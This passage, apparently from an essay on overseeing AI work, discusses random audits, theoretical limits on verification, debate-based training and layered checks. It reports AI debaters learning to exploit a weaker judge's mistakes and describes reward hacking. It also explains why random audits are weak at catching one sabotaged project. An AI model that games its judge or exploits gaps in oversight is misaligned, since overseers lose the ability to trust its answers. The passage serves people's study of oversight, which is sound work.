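The proposal requires little attention because it relies on sampling. If staff don't understand a quarter of their projects, auditing 17 at random gives a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of those, since 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. With six people at each meeting, the audits take about 150 person-hours, plus preparation. Reaching the same 99 percent chance takes 90 audits if the share is 5 percent, and about 4,600 if only one project in a thousand is a problem. Random audits can therefore reveal that a company's staff have generally lost track of their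 work, but they are a poor way to find one sabotaged project.

A pass doesn't mean the work is safe, because people can understand a design well and still overlook a flaw in it. Staff would have to explain how the parts fit together, which is what the two engineers who each counted on generator 2 got wrong. Staff wouldn't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

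No AI company has tried the audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that companies in a race would be tempted to weaken the audits, and that auditors who depend on a company for money or access might hesitate to fail it.

### Which limits could move

Nayebi's bounds and the undecidability of harm for arbitrary programs are theorems, so no future AI will get around them. People can still choose problems to which the theorems don't apply, for example by giving an AI ten objectives instead of a million, or by accepting only programs that come with a proof that they are harmless.

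The success rates in the experiments were measured on particular models, most of which newer ones have since overtaken, and better training could raise or lower the rates. Carro and colleagues mention two recent attempts at such training. In one, training debaters with a weaker AI as judge made them more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that training by debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

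Developers can also test an overseer before relying on it. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. In their experiments, a single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, so developers could drop the later rounds to save the judge's time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting an AI's answer only if it passes several checks, each with a known limit on how often it passes a false claim. If that limit is one in five and the checks are independent, three checks together will pass less than 1% of false claims.

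A company can start another thousand AI agents in an afternoon, but it can't add competent review that quickly, because new reviewers need years to become good at the work. A proof checker saves far more time than extra reviewers do, but only on work that can be specified exactly, so a competent person still has to check the drawings for a hospital's wiring.
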